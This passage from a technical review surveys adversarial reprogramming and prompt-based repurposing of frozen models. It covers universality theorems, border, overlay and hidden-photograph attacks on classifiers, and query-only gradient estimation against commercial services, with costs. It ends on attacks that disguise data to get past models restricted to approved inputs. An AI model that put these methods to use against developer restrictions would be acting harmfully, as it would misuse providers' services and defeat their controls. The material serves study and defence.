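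Petrov, Torr and Bibi use a much simpler construction in a second paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024). They specify H and V for a single attention head and prove that, for any continuous function of one input vector on a sphere, some prefix makes the head approximate that function. Each prefix vector stores a location on the sphere and the function's value there. The head averages the stored values, giving more weight to locations near the input. For functions of a sequence of T tokens, they construct a transformer with T + 2 attention layers.

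The prefix length they can guarantee is enormous. For a smooth function on a sphere of m dimensions, with m at least 8, it grows as

ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²),

where ε is the error. When m is 8, the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by about 10¹¹⁴. They note that the bound may not be tight. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) greatly reduces the number of tokens in a similar theorem, but only by putting an unusual activation function in the transformer's first layer.

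*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting with ordinary tokens is Turing-complete. It constructs a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes, written in instructions such as "move left", "write 1" and "jump to instruction k if this cell is 0". The transformer interprets the program by writing each step of the execution into its output as a chain of thought, and it uses that record to work out the machine's current state.

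The prompt's length depends on the program, not the input, and no single length is enough for every function. A computation that takes t steps on a standard Turing machine needs at most on the order of t log t steps of written reasoning. Without those written steps, transformers can't even tell whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd number of ones. The attention formula describes one pass over fixed content, but each token the model writes becomes new content for the next pass, so the model can do more than the formula seems to allow. Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention that puts all its weight on the highest score.

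This theorem is less of a threat to restrictions than it may sound, because the prompt contains the whole algorithm, and an attacker who can write it could run it on any computer. If the developer is withholding information, such as the plot of a book, the attacker would have to put that information in the prompt. The theorem is more relevant to a service that wants to stop customers from using its computing power for unapproved work.

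### Why the results don't conflict

The three universality theorems show that there is *some* transformer that can do any task in a large class, given the right prompt for each. A developer needs to know whether any prompt can make one particular model do one particular task, and all three theorems are compatible with the answer being no. Petrov and colleagues call the weights in their construction for sequences "highly unlikely to occur" in a transformer trained on real data.

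The attention formula explains both kinds of result. With n prefix vectors, the output moves towards a weighted average of Vs₁ to Vs_n, with weights that depend on x_i. The universal head has an H that lets different prefix vectors dominate for different inputs, so the average can approximate almost any function of x_i. The head also has a large negative term that suppresses attention to the content tokens, which makes a_i nearly one. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the division of attention among the vectors hardly varied with the input, so each prefix added roughly the same vector every time.

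Wang and colleagues also prove that for a given one-layer transformer, there are small datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise. This follows from the mixing formula. If two texts end in the same token but need different answers, the prefix pulls the head's original outputs at that token, t₁ and t₂, towards the same point v, because v depends only on the final token. To turn them into the required outputs, z₁ and z₂, v must lie on both the line from t₁ through z₁ and the line from t₂ through z₂. In three or more dimensions, two lines usually don't meet. The proof assumes that the MLP is restrictive enough that few other head outputs would give the right answers.

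Wang and colleagues give conditions on the weights of deeper transformers under which a prompt can at best make the model memorise data in which no two inputs share an answer. Under those conditions, even a yes-or-no task with three questions would be impossible, because at least two of the questions must share an answer. The proof covers only weights that meet the conditions, so it doesn't rule out reprogramming transformers in general.

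### Learned vectors and ordinary tokens

A learned vector can take vastly more values than a token. If the vocabulary has three tokens, and the prompt, question and answer are each one token long, there are 3³ = 27 ways to assign answers to the questions, but the prompt can select at most three of them. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single learned vector can select any of the 27. The vector stores the answer to each question in a separate coordinate, and the transformer looks up the coordinate for the question it is given.

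They also found that a learned vector can draw more outputs from a trained model than a single token can. Using each of the 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-7B, an early member of Meta's Llama series, as the prompt produced 24,426 different completions. Varying one learned vector instead produced at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and the search wasn't exhaustive.

A longer text prompt can make up some of the difference. A vector of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so about 4,400 tokens could encode the same vector. In principle, the universal transformer of 2024 could also work with text if each learned vector were replaced by a sequence of tokens. But the model would have to decode these sequences, and counting bits doesn't show that a trained model can.

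The same kind of counting shows a limit on what prompts of ordinary tokens can do. There are about 2¹⁴⁹⁷ prompts of 100 tokens from that vocabulary, but a list of 2,000 yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. Whatever the model's weights, almost none of those sets can have a 100-token prompt that produces it. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers to within a given loss if prompts may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers.

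They also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of polynomial length exists is NP-complete, even for one question with one required answer. No known method efficiently solves every case of an NP-complete problem. This gives a developer little protection, because the result concerns the hardest cases, which are built from logic puzzles, and an attacker needs to find only one prompt for one model. It is a bigger problem for an auditor, who can't expect an efficient general procedure for confirming that no prompt unlocks a task.

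In the setting Yu and colleagues analyse, prompts much shorter than the task rarely help a transformer that fails without one. Much longer prompts tend to produce the same answer to every question that has the same length and last token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the task's can avoid both problems. To find a prompt that works on new questions, an attacker needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the prompt's length.

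### Weights that nobody designed

More recent theory has begun to address trained transformers as well as specially constructed ones. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities learned in training and updates them using the prompt as evidence. In the digit experiment with four tasks, each task starts with a probability of 25%. A prompt that is 100 times as likely under ascending sorting as under any of the other tasks raises the probability of ascending sorting to 97%. No prompt can raise a probability that starts at zero, and Genewein and colleagues argue that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the model's weights.

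This fits the four-task results well, but it is harder to reconcile with the model that sorted and then added one, a combination absent from its training. A network can generalise beyond the mixture of tasks it was trained on, so its effective starting probabilities are hard to know. Learned vectors that match no token are also hard to treat as evidence, because they never appeared in training and the model has no learned probabilities for them.

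Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, prove two limits that apply to a transformer with any weights. First, the number of input–output pairs it can reliably memorise from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length, so the advantage of learned vectors over text can also grow at most linearly. Second, beyond a certain number of pairs, the fraction of possible answer sets that any prompt at all can produce falls exponentially.

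Meyer and colleagues criticise universality proofs that depend on specially built transformers. They calculate that one published construction would need a prompt longer than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two pairs. However, their own upper bound is a limited guarantee. It depends on the maximum size of the vectors, and an attacker with full access can make vectors much larger than those of real words. It also concerns arbitrary sets of answers, and the answers to a withheld task may be among the few sets that a prompt can still produce, particularly if the model has already learned the task.

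Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remove the need for designed weights in one simple case. They take a transformer with a single attention layer, a single head and random weights, and prove that with probability one, a soft prompt can make it approximate any reasonably smooth function of one query token. Each prompt vector p_i stores an example, an input x_i with its answer y_i. The attacker finds p_i by solving a set of linear equations that make its score high for queries near x_i and its contribution equal to y_i. Random matrices almost always allow a solution. The output is then close to

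Σ y_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2h²),

an average of the stored answers that favours nearby examples, where h sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. If the prompt stores the answer 10 at x = 1 and 30 at x = 3, and h is 1, a query at 1.5 returns about 15.4.

This construction needs a far shorter prompt than the earlier ones. For a function of limited steepness on a two-dimensional surface, a prompt 100 times as long reduces the average squared error about tenfold, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the size of the vectors also grows with prompt length, though more slowly in wider networks. Many language models rescale vectors to a standard size before attention, which would interfere with the method.

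A random transformer, like the random image networks that Englert and Lazić reprogrammed, has no skills to bring out, so all the information about the new function comes from the examples in the prompt. But the theorem covers functions of a single token, so it doesn't apply to tasks that require relating one part of the text to another, such as counting repeated digits, where the prefixes of Petrov and colleagues failed.

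## Full-access experiments on image, text and audio classifiers

A proof can show that a suitable input exists, but an attacker still has to find it, usually for a network trained for an unrelated purpose. Elsayed and colleagues tried to find such inputs for six image classifiers from the Inception and ResNet families, all trained on ImageNet. They had full access to each network.

### Counting squares with a photograph classifier

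In the counting task described earlier, identical white squares fill between one and ten of 16 possible positions. The attacker builds the full image X in two steps:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

X = X̃ + P.

Here X̃ is the counting picture centred on an otherwise empty full-size canvas, and W has one adjustable number for each of the three colours of every pixel. The mask M is 0 where the counting picture goes and 1 everywhere else, so multiplying W by M entry by entry (⊙) confines the program to the border's 264,315 numbers. The tanh function squeezes each of them into the range from −1 to 1, which is also the pixel range of the networks' training images.

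The attacker trains W with the loss given earlier. The first ten labels in ImageNet's list stand for the counts, so "white shark" stands for three squares. If a picture has three squares and the network gives "white shark" a probability of 50%, the first term of the loss, −log P(h_g(y) | X), is 0.69. At 99%, it is 0.01.

Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate program for each network and tested it on 100,000 pictures. They then used the same method to classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and small photographs from CIFAR-10. Guessing would score about 10% on each task.

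| Network | Counting | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Scrambled digits | Digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 97.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 97.2% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 96.8% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 96.9% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 96.8% | 17.6% |
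| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 97.2% | 93.3% |

The programs also worked on examples they weren't trained on. Inception V3 scored 97.8% on the digits used to train its program and 97.5% on new ones. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, where it scored 73.1% on training images and 69.1% on new ones.

Counting the squares is easy. They are all the same size, so the total brightness of the picture should be enough to give the answer. Digits are also easy, since even a linear classifier can classify about 90% of them correctly. The CIFAR-10 photographs are the hardest of the three tasks, and the reprogrammed networks did only about as well on them as a simple fully connected network. Ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 had passed 90% accuracy years earlier.

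### What the controls rule out

The attack doesn't depend on any visible resemblance between the new data and the old. Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the digits' pixels, removing the strokes and curves that a network trained on photographs might already detect, and trained new programs. Accuracy stayed near 97%, and four of the six networks did better on scrambled digits than on intact ones. The networks' original training may still help in more general ways.

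The border is the same for every digit and the lookup table is fixed, so the network itself must distinguish a 3 from an 8. Most networks with random weights couldn't do this, but an untrained ResNet-50 reached 93.3%, which shows that prior training isn't required. Englert and Lazić later confirmed this with several other architectures.

Elsayed and colleagues also reprogrammed a version of Inception V3 that had undergone adversarial training, a common defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data. It classified digits with 97.5% accuracy, the same as the ordinary version. Adversarial training usually prepares a network for small changes to the kind of picture it was built for, but a reprogramming border can be as strong as the attacker likes and surrounds a different kind of picture. Developers therefore can't assume that a defence against ordinary adversarial examples also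 works against reprogramming.

The program can be inconspicuous. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed Inception V3 to read digits by using a much smaller border, and by using one that was nearly invisible. Both worked, with lower accuracy, so a filter that detects only large, garish borders would miss some attacks.

They also hid the whole task inside an ordinary photograph, using

X = clip(photo + α tanh(shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M))).

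The shuffle scatters the digit's pixels across the image in the same order for every digit. The small number α makes the digit and the program faint, and clip keeps the result within the permitted range of pixel values. The network still classified the digits, though again less accurately. A person checking the uploads might see nothing odd about any single image, but a service that compared them would have a better chance of noticing the attack, because the attacker used the same photograph every time.

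### Text classifiers

Since tokens can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, replaced each token of the new task with a token from the frozen model's vocabulary. The replacement at position i depends on the original token t_i and its two neighbours on either side, through the sum

h_i = θ[0, t_{i+2}] + θ[1, t_{i+1}] + θ[2, t_i] + θ[3, t_{i−1}] + θ[4, t_{i−2}].

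Each θ[j, t] is a learned list of scores, one for every token the frozen model accepts. The program converts the totals into probabilities and draws the new token from them. To get gradients during training, Neekhara and colleagues fed the model weighted mixtures of tokens and gradually sharpened each mixture until it was almost a single token. The finished program produces ordinary tokens, so someone who trains it with full access to a model could use it against a copy that accepts only typed text.

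They tested convolutional networks and two kinds of LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The original tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, sorting surnames by language, and judging whether film reviews were positive. The table gives the range of accuracy across networks for each new task.

| New task | Reprogrammed, trained | Reprogrammed, untrained | One-layer classifier | Full classifiers built for the task |
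|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, five languages | 97.0–99.7% | 44.3–93.1% | 71.5% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Questions, six types | 95.2–97.6% | 28.2–80.0% | 83.8% | 96.7–98.3% |
| Arabic tweets, positive or negative | 83.5–88.3% | 50.0–84.3% | 74.8% | 87.3–88.8% |

The trained networks did nearly as well as classifiers built for the purpose, but it is less clear that they did all of the classification themselves. In one experiment, the program sent surnames to a network that sorts questions. It turned the Portuguese name Ferreiro into a string containing "Who" twice, and the network classified the string as a question about a person, which was the label assigned to Portuguese. The program had apparently learned to replace letter combinations typical of a language with words typical of a question type. If so, it did part of the task itself, which is a step towards an attacker counting the squares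 and then submitting a photograph of an ostrich to get the label that stands for that count.

Neekhara and colleagues tried to measure the program's contribution with the one-layer classifier in the table, which uses the same five-token windows and averages the results over the whole text. It did much worse than the reprogrammed networks, and they conclude that the attack exploits features the networks had learned. But the one-layer classifier is too weak a test, because the same kind of program correctly classified 93.1% of surnames with an untrained convolutional network. Training the networks on their original tasks helped in all 15 of their comparisons, but the gain ranged from less than 3 percentage points to 67.

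### Image classifiers that read text and DNA

In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021), the same group, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, later made image classifiers work on sequences. Their program gives every token a learned patch of colour and lays the patches out in order on an image 384 pixels wide. Each new class has ten ImageNet labels, any of which counts as a prediction of that class. The frozen models were three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

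A reprogrammed ResNet-50 judged whether Yelp reviews were positive with 93.3% accuracy, only slightly better than the 92.5% scored by a simple classifier that used only word frequencies. A program can give favourable words one kind of patch and unfavourable words another, so the network needs to do little more than detect which kind is more common. On film reviews, the most accurate reprogrammed model was a vision transformer with random weights.

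The DNA tasks are better evidence. In one, the model has to detect whether a stretch of 60 DNA letters contains a boundary between two kinds of gene region, and which direction the boundary runs. Letter frequencies are almost useless here, giving 51.4% accuracy on three classes. The program gives the same letter the same patch wherever it appears, so it can't find a boundary by itself, and the network has to combine the letters. The four reprogrammed networks scored 92.0% to 95.3%, compared with 93.3% for the better of two neural networks trained from scratch. But an untrained Inception network reached 91.2%, so combining the letters doesn't always require anything learned from photographs. The other two untrained convolutional networks scored about 50%.

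On a second DNA task, predicting whether a sequence wraps around a particular protein, the reprogrammed networks scored 78.2–82.6%. The better of the networks trained from scratch scored 86.8%, and a classifier based on the frequencies of short runs of letters scored 78.9%.

Neekhara and colleagues also hid these programs in a photograph, changing each pixel by at most a tenth of the full brightness range. This lowered accuracy by no more than half a percentage point on the boundary task and by five or six points on the protein task.

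Restricting which labels an attacker can see may not help much either if the service returns probabilities. Neekhara and colleagues gave the attacker the probabilities of only three ImageNet labels and trained a linear layer to map them to 14 topics. The vision transformer still classified 96.3% of encyclopedia entries correctly, but ResNet-50 classified only 83.2% correctly. Three probabilities can vary continuously, so they can carry far more information than the name of one label out of three.

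### Speech models that classify other signals

Like sound, electrocardiograms and the readings of many industrial sensors are single signals that vary over time. *Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021) used this similarity to reprogram a small model trained to recognise spoken commands in one-second recordings. The program, which has about 16,000 adjustable numbers, places one or more copies of the new signal in the recording and fills the remaining space with learned values. The attacker assigns each new class an equal number of randomly chosen commands and averages the model's probabilities for them.

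The reprogrammed model equalled or beat the best published accuracy on 19 of 30 standard tasks. Its mean accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 88.0% for the best published results. The difference is too small to mean much, especially as Yang and colleagues report the best of 50 combinations of settings for each task. Even so, one frozen speech model competed with a collection of methods designed for such data.

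Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same speech model on each task, and its mean accuracy was only 57.6%. On a task with seven classes, the fine-tuned model scored 9.5%, below the 14% expected from random guessing, so the fine-tuning had plainly failed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that changing the input is better than changing the weights. Some tasks had only a few dozen training examples, which may be too few to adjust a whole network without more care.

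A speech model with 62 million weights was harder to reprogram than one with 200,000. The larger model recognised commands almost as accurately, but its mean accuracy on the new tasks was 67.0%.

### Newer visual methods and the output mapping

Recent research on image classifiers has focused more on how the attacker, or the legitimate customer, reads the outputs. *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (2022) keeps a lookup table with one ImageNet label for each new class but reassigns the labels as the program changes. In *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024) replaced the table with probabilities, so every ImageNet label counts to some degree towards every new class. The attacker or customer can go further by training a linear layer on all 1,000 output scores.

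Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, asked how much remains for the program to do when the outputs are read well. They leave the program at its starting value, pass the labelled pictures through the frozen network once, and give each new class c the score

g_c(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c.

The vector z holds the network's 1,000 scores for a picture, μ_c is the average of those vectors for class c, and π_c is the class's share of the examples. The matrix Σ describes how the scores vary together within a class, so the formula gives less weight to differences that are mostly noise. The resulting classifier is linear and can be fitted without gradients. It resembles the standard technique of linear probing, which trains a linear classifier on a frozen network's internal features, but it needs only the network's outputs.

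The table compares these methods on ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier. The averages cover 12 tasks, including classifying flowers, textures, traffic signs and satellite pictures. A border surrounds the new picture, while an overlay covers it. The last column gives results for one of the 12 tasks, reading house numbers in street photographs. The results for the first three methods come from Cai and colleagues.

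| How the outputs are read | Training of the program | Border, average | Overlay, average | Overlay, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label for each class, reassigned during training | 200 rounds | 40.6% | 43.2% | 78.3% |
| Probabilities linking labels to classes | 200 rounds | 46.7% | 50.7% | 78.8% |
| Linear layer trained with the program | 200 rounds | 56.3% | 60.8% | 83.7% |
| Linear classifier fitted in one pass | None | 54.7% | 69.1% | 60.6% |
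| The same, then refined | 20 rounds | 57.0% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

The linear classifier with an overlay that does nothing beat every method that had trained the overlay for 200 rounds. With a border, it did slightly worse than the linear layer trained alongside the program. Li and colleagues also report 68.6% for a border, but that figure isn't comparable with the others because they enlarged the pictures and the earlier methods did not.

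Much of what recent papers call visual reprogramming therefore seems to be ordinary classification of a frozen network's outputs. For example, *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) adapts CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and shows that the finished system reduces exactly to a single linear classifier.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern with CLIP, using 16 labelled pictures per class. Their single pass averaged 77.2% over 11 tasks and four versions of CLIP, against 71.4% for the strongest 2025 method in their comparison. Training the program afterwards lowered the average to 77.0%. On one set of flower photographs, the single pass took 17 seconds, while the 2025 method took about an hour and was 13 points less accurate.

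House numbers are the clearest exception. The linear classifier got only 60.6% of them right, but refining the overlay raised this to 84.7%, and even a trained overlay with a plain lookup table reached 78.3%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how little the task resembles ImageNet. The network's scores for a photograph of a dog already contain a good deal of information about its breed, but its scores for a house number contain much less about the digit until an overlay changes them. Tasks like this are the better test of reprogramming in the narrow sense, where the attacker controls the input and reads the outputs with a simple table.

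In that narrow sense, progress since 2018 has been slow. A trained overlay with a lookup table gave ResNet-18 an accuracy of 68.9% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as Inception V3 had reached with a border. Using a stronger frozen network made more difference. With a border and the same kind of table, ResNet-18 scored 65.5%, and a much larger network trained on Instagram pictures scored 81.7%. On the finer task of identifying car models, the border and table scored only 4.5% with ResNet-18 and 7.0% with the larger network, while the linear layer reached 14.3% and 50.5%. The larger network's outputs clearly contained useful information about cars that was lost when the table used one label for each class.

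### Harmless tasks and undefended models

In all these experiments, the attacker already had labelled examples of the new task, usually thousands. Anyone with that much data could have trained a classifier without the frozen model, and on most of the text and DNA tasks it would have done about as well or better. The attacker mainly gains someone else's computing power. Neekhara and colleagues found that, for a 500-token sequence, the adversarial program took 8 milliseconds on the attacker's processor, compared with 162 for an LSTM classifier. This is a concern for a company that pays for the servers, but it is a different problem from a model helping people do something they couldn't otherwise do.

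The models had also not learned the new tasks beforehand, so the inputs could not have been restoring a hidden skill. Nobody had trained the networks to refuse a task or to perform badly outside an approved one. The adversarially trained Inception V3 came closest to a defended model, but its developers had trained it to resist a different attack.

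## Query-only experiments, including models restricted to approved data

The attackers in those experiments could all compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the model's output. An online service returns only the output, but a customer can find the effect of a small change by submitting both versions of the input and comparing the outputs.

### Estimating gradients from queries

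Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, built a complete attack on this idea. The program is the same kind of border that made a photograph classifier count squares. Let W hold its d adjustable numbers, and let f(W) be the loss, which the attacker works out from the scores the service returns. The attacker picks a random direction U of length one, takes a small step β along it, and calculates

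d · [f(W + βU) − f(W)]/β · U.

The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises along U, and multiplying by U turns that slope into a vector. The factor d compensates for the small share of the gradient that a single random direction captures. The attacker averages the results for q directions and moves W slightly in the direction opposite to the average.

Suppose W has only two numbers, the loss is 2.00 and β is 0.01. A step along (0.6, 0.8) raises the loss to 2.05, so the slope is 5 and the estimate is 2 × 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). A step along (0.8, −0.6) leaves the loss unchanged, so the estimate is (0, 0). The two estimates average to (3, 4), which is the true gradient.

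Two perpendicular directions are enough in two dimensions, but a border has many more dimensions. Placing a picture 200 pixels wide inside one 299 pixels wide leaves about 148,000 border values. On average, 25 random directions capture only one part in 6,000 of the gradient's squared length. Each estimate is therefore mostly noise, but the noise changes from step to step and partly cancels, while the small useful part adds up.

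The attacker has to send every picture once with the current program and once for each direction, so

queries = steps × pictures per step × (q + 1).

With 20 pictures and 25 directions, one step takes 520 queries. An attacker with full access would get the exact gradient by running the same 20 pictures through the network once and backpropagating. To keep the estimate equally accurate, the number of directions, q, has to grow in proportion to the number of adjustable values, so large programs take many queries to learn this way.

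### Medical images and commercial services

Tsai and colleagues first tried the attack on ImageNet classifiers that they ran themselves but treated as closed. The new tasks were recognising autism from maps of correlated activity between brain regions, grading diabetic eye disease, and identifying types of skin lesion. These are the results for ResNet-50.

| New task | Query-only program | Full-access program | Fine-tuned network |
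|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, two classes | 70.3% | 73.0% | 52.9% |
| Diabetic eye disease, five grades | 79.3% | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Skin lesions, seven types | 81.7% | 82.1% | 76.9% |

Without gradients, scores fell by less than three percentage points on each task. The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing, because the fine-tuning probably went wrong on the autism task. The fine-tuned network did hardly better than guessing, while two specialised methods scored 65.4% and 69.4%.

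They then attacked models on two commercial services. Clarifai sold a two-label filter for sexual images and a broader moderation model with five labels. Microsoft's Custom Vision lets customers train a model without seeing its internals, and Tsai and colleagues had used it to train a traffic-sign classifier.

| Model | New task | Queries | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, sexual images | Autism | 24,000 | $23.20 | 65.7% |
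| Clarifai, moderation | Autism | 23,800 | $23.04 | 67.3% |
| Clarifai, moderation | Diabetic eye disease | 26,400 | $31.68 | 72.8% |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 10,230 | $20.46 | 67.8% |

Fewer queries gave worse programs. With 1,860 queries to the traffic-sign model, accuracy was 48%, no better than guessing, and with 5,580 it was 62%. Even the largest of these Microsoft runs amounted to only one pass through the 930 training pictures.

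The autism test set had only 104 pictures, so chance could shift these accuracies by several points, and the table can't show which service was easiest to reprogram. The result for eye disease isn't impressive either. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 73.4%, although it had twice as many training pictures. The experiment does show that a stranger could get a content filter to do a rough version of a medical task for the price of a cheap meal, plus one query for every picture classified afterwards.

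### Older methods on newer models

*Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, a paper from April 2026 by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, compared this attack with a later one called *BlackVIP* (2023). BlackVIP replaces the fixed border with a small network that draws a pattern for each picture. It also estimates gradients differently, by shifting all the adjustable numbers at once in a random pattern Δ and then shifting them the opposite way. The slope for each number is

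[ℓ(P + cΔ) − ℓ(P − cΔ)]/(2cΔ_i),

where ℓ is the loss, P the adjustable numbers, c the size of the shift and Δ_i the entry of Δ for that number. This takes two queries per picture however many numbers there are, but the result is still noisy.

The comparison used CLIP, which matches images with text, on ten tasks with 16 labelled pictures per class. CLIP's average accuracy without any program was 57.2%. The 2020 method raised it to 61.4% with 613 million queries, and BlackVIP reached 62.9% with 754 million. A program trained with full access reached 74.4%. At Clarifai's 2020 price of about a dollar per thousand queries, 613 million queries would cost roughly $600,000.

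Zhang and colleagues also tested three other models on sorting satellite pictures into ten kinds of land use. LLaVA is an open model that answers questions about images, and GPT-4o is a 2024 OpenAI model available only as a service. The last column gives the accuracy of a different approach, in which the attacker trains a local model.

| Model | No program | 2020 method | BlackVIP | Local model |
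|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40.1% | 34.1% | 39.4% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 59.1% | 60.1% | 87.2% |
| Clarifai | not applicable | 68.1% | 72.1% | 83.2% |

On LLaVA, both older methods made the model slightly worse. But a program trained with full access to LLaVA reached 91.3%, so a good program existed that the query-only searches had failed to find. A developer who saw only the failed searches could easily conclude that LLaVA was hard to reprogram.

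No such check is possible with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues think it resists the attack because it can disregard the added pattern. In one example, it described the alteration to a picture of a flower but still relied on the flower's real features. They may be right, but the failure has two other possible explanations. First, GPT-4o doesn't return probabilities for image classes, so the researchers asked it to write a confidence score for each class, and these scores may not respond to tiny changes in the picture. Second, the search was much shorter. The reported costs imply between 32,000 and 48,000 training queries, compared with at least a million for LLaVA.

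Judging by the costs, Clarifai received about as many queries as GPT-4o. Clarifai returns real probabilities, and the older methods got most pictures right on it. The GPT-4o result is therefore not evidence that newer services are safe from reprogramming through images.

### When the remote model no longer does the work

The best-performing method in that table makes few queries to the service. The attacker sends each training picture to the service once, unaltered, and records the probabilities it returns. The attacker then downloads a public image network and trains one new layer on it to reproduce those probabilities. Finally, the attacker uses exact gradients to learn a border for this local network, without contacting the service again. For the satellite pictures, this took 160 queries, which cost about 30 cents with GPT-4o.

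After that single pass, the local network does all the classifying, so the service is used only to train it. With CLIP as the service, the finished system classified 85.7% of the satellite pictures correctly. Without CLIP, a border on the local network reached 70.6%, and a border combined with a newly trained output layer reached 80.1%. The service therefore added between 6 and 15 points, depending on which local method is the fairer comparison.

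The approach did worse where the service model was much stronger than the local network. CLIP identified 85.9% of dishes in food photographs without any program, and the local system identified 68.8%. For car models the figures were 65.2% and 43.2%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a service model trained on a million skin images with a local network trained on everyday photographs. The service alone scored 62.5% on skin lesions and the local system scored 63.6%, a gain of about one point.

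A developer who withholds a task usually worries about abilities that people can't easily get elsewhere, and a single pass seems least able to copy those. Once someone has copied the knowledge for an ordinary task, they no longer use the developer's computing power, but the developer also can't see what they use that knowledge for.

### Searching for readable programs

In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, from October 2026, Cerreta and Costa search for programs that a person can read, unlike a learned border, which looks like coloured static. Each program is a tree that cuts the image into rectangles and gives an instruction for each, such as "make the upper left darker" or "tint the right half". The search starts with 32 random trees and scores each by how strongly the classifier favours the intended label on examples of each class, with a small penalty for deep trees. It then keeps the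 best trees, recombines and mutates them, and repeats.

Their first target was a classifier of handwritten digits. They let the output "4" stand for the letter A and "8" for B, and with the best mask, the classifier sorted 96% of new letters correctly. They acknowledge that this task was close to the original one; A looks rather like a 4, and B like an 8.

The other target was a published classifier that labels images as normal or "not safe for work". Placing one fixed mask over every photograph made it classify faces instead. With masks from three separate searches, it distinguished Black from white faces with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy. For age (up to 25, or older) and for sex, accuracy was only 64–66%, where guessing would give 50%. Combining the three masks for each task by weighted vote raised accuracy to 87% for race, 68% for age and 69% for sex.

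With a fixed mask, as with a fixed border, the classifier must be separating the groups. Cerreta and Costa argue that the masks expose the classifier's existing biases. However, overall brightness may largely separate light from dark skin, and almost any image classifier responds to brightness. The much weaker results for age and sex fit that simpler explanation.

It is also doubtful that this attacker had query-only access. The search concentrates on the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier, which it finds with a published technique that normally requires gradients. A full search can take about 26 million queries. This was practical because the researchers ran the classifier on their own computer. At a dollar per thousand queries, one mask would cost about $26,000.

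### Models trained to fail outside approved data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, proposed a training method that lets owners control which data a model works on. One of their examples is a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants it to fail for teenagers.

Ordinary training lowers a model's error on the approved data, L_S. Non-transferable learning lowers

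L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis),

where L_A is the error on unapproved data, L_dis measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of data internally, and α and β are constants. Because of the minus sign, the model is rewarded for making mistakes on unapproved data. The cap β stops this reward from growing without limit and drowning out the approved task.

L_dis is a scaled and capped version of the maximum mean discrepancy. The similarity between two internal representations, z and z′, is e^(−‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are far apart. The discrepancy is the average similarity among approved examples, plus the average among unapproved ones, minus twice the average between the two groups. It is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 if all the examples have the same representation, and 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 if each group has a single representation far from the other's.

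Wang and colleagues included this term because otherwise only the model's final layers might learn to tell the groups apart. The earlier layers would still represent both groups in the same way, so someone could restore the missing performance by retraining the final layers on a few labelled examples.

If the developer does not know in advance what data to exclude, they train a generator to produce versions of the approved data altered to varying degrees, and treat those as unapproved.

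### Disguising unapproved images

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, tested whether an attacker can get around a model's restriction to approved data without changing its weights. Their attack, JailNTL, trains a network to make unapproved images look like approved ones. A second network learns to tell the disguised images from real approved ones, and the two are trained against each other.

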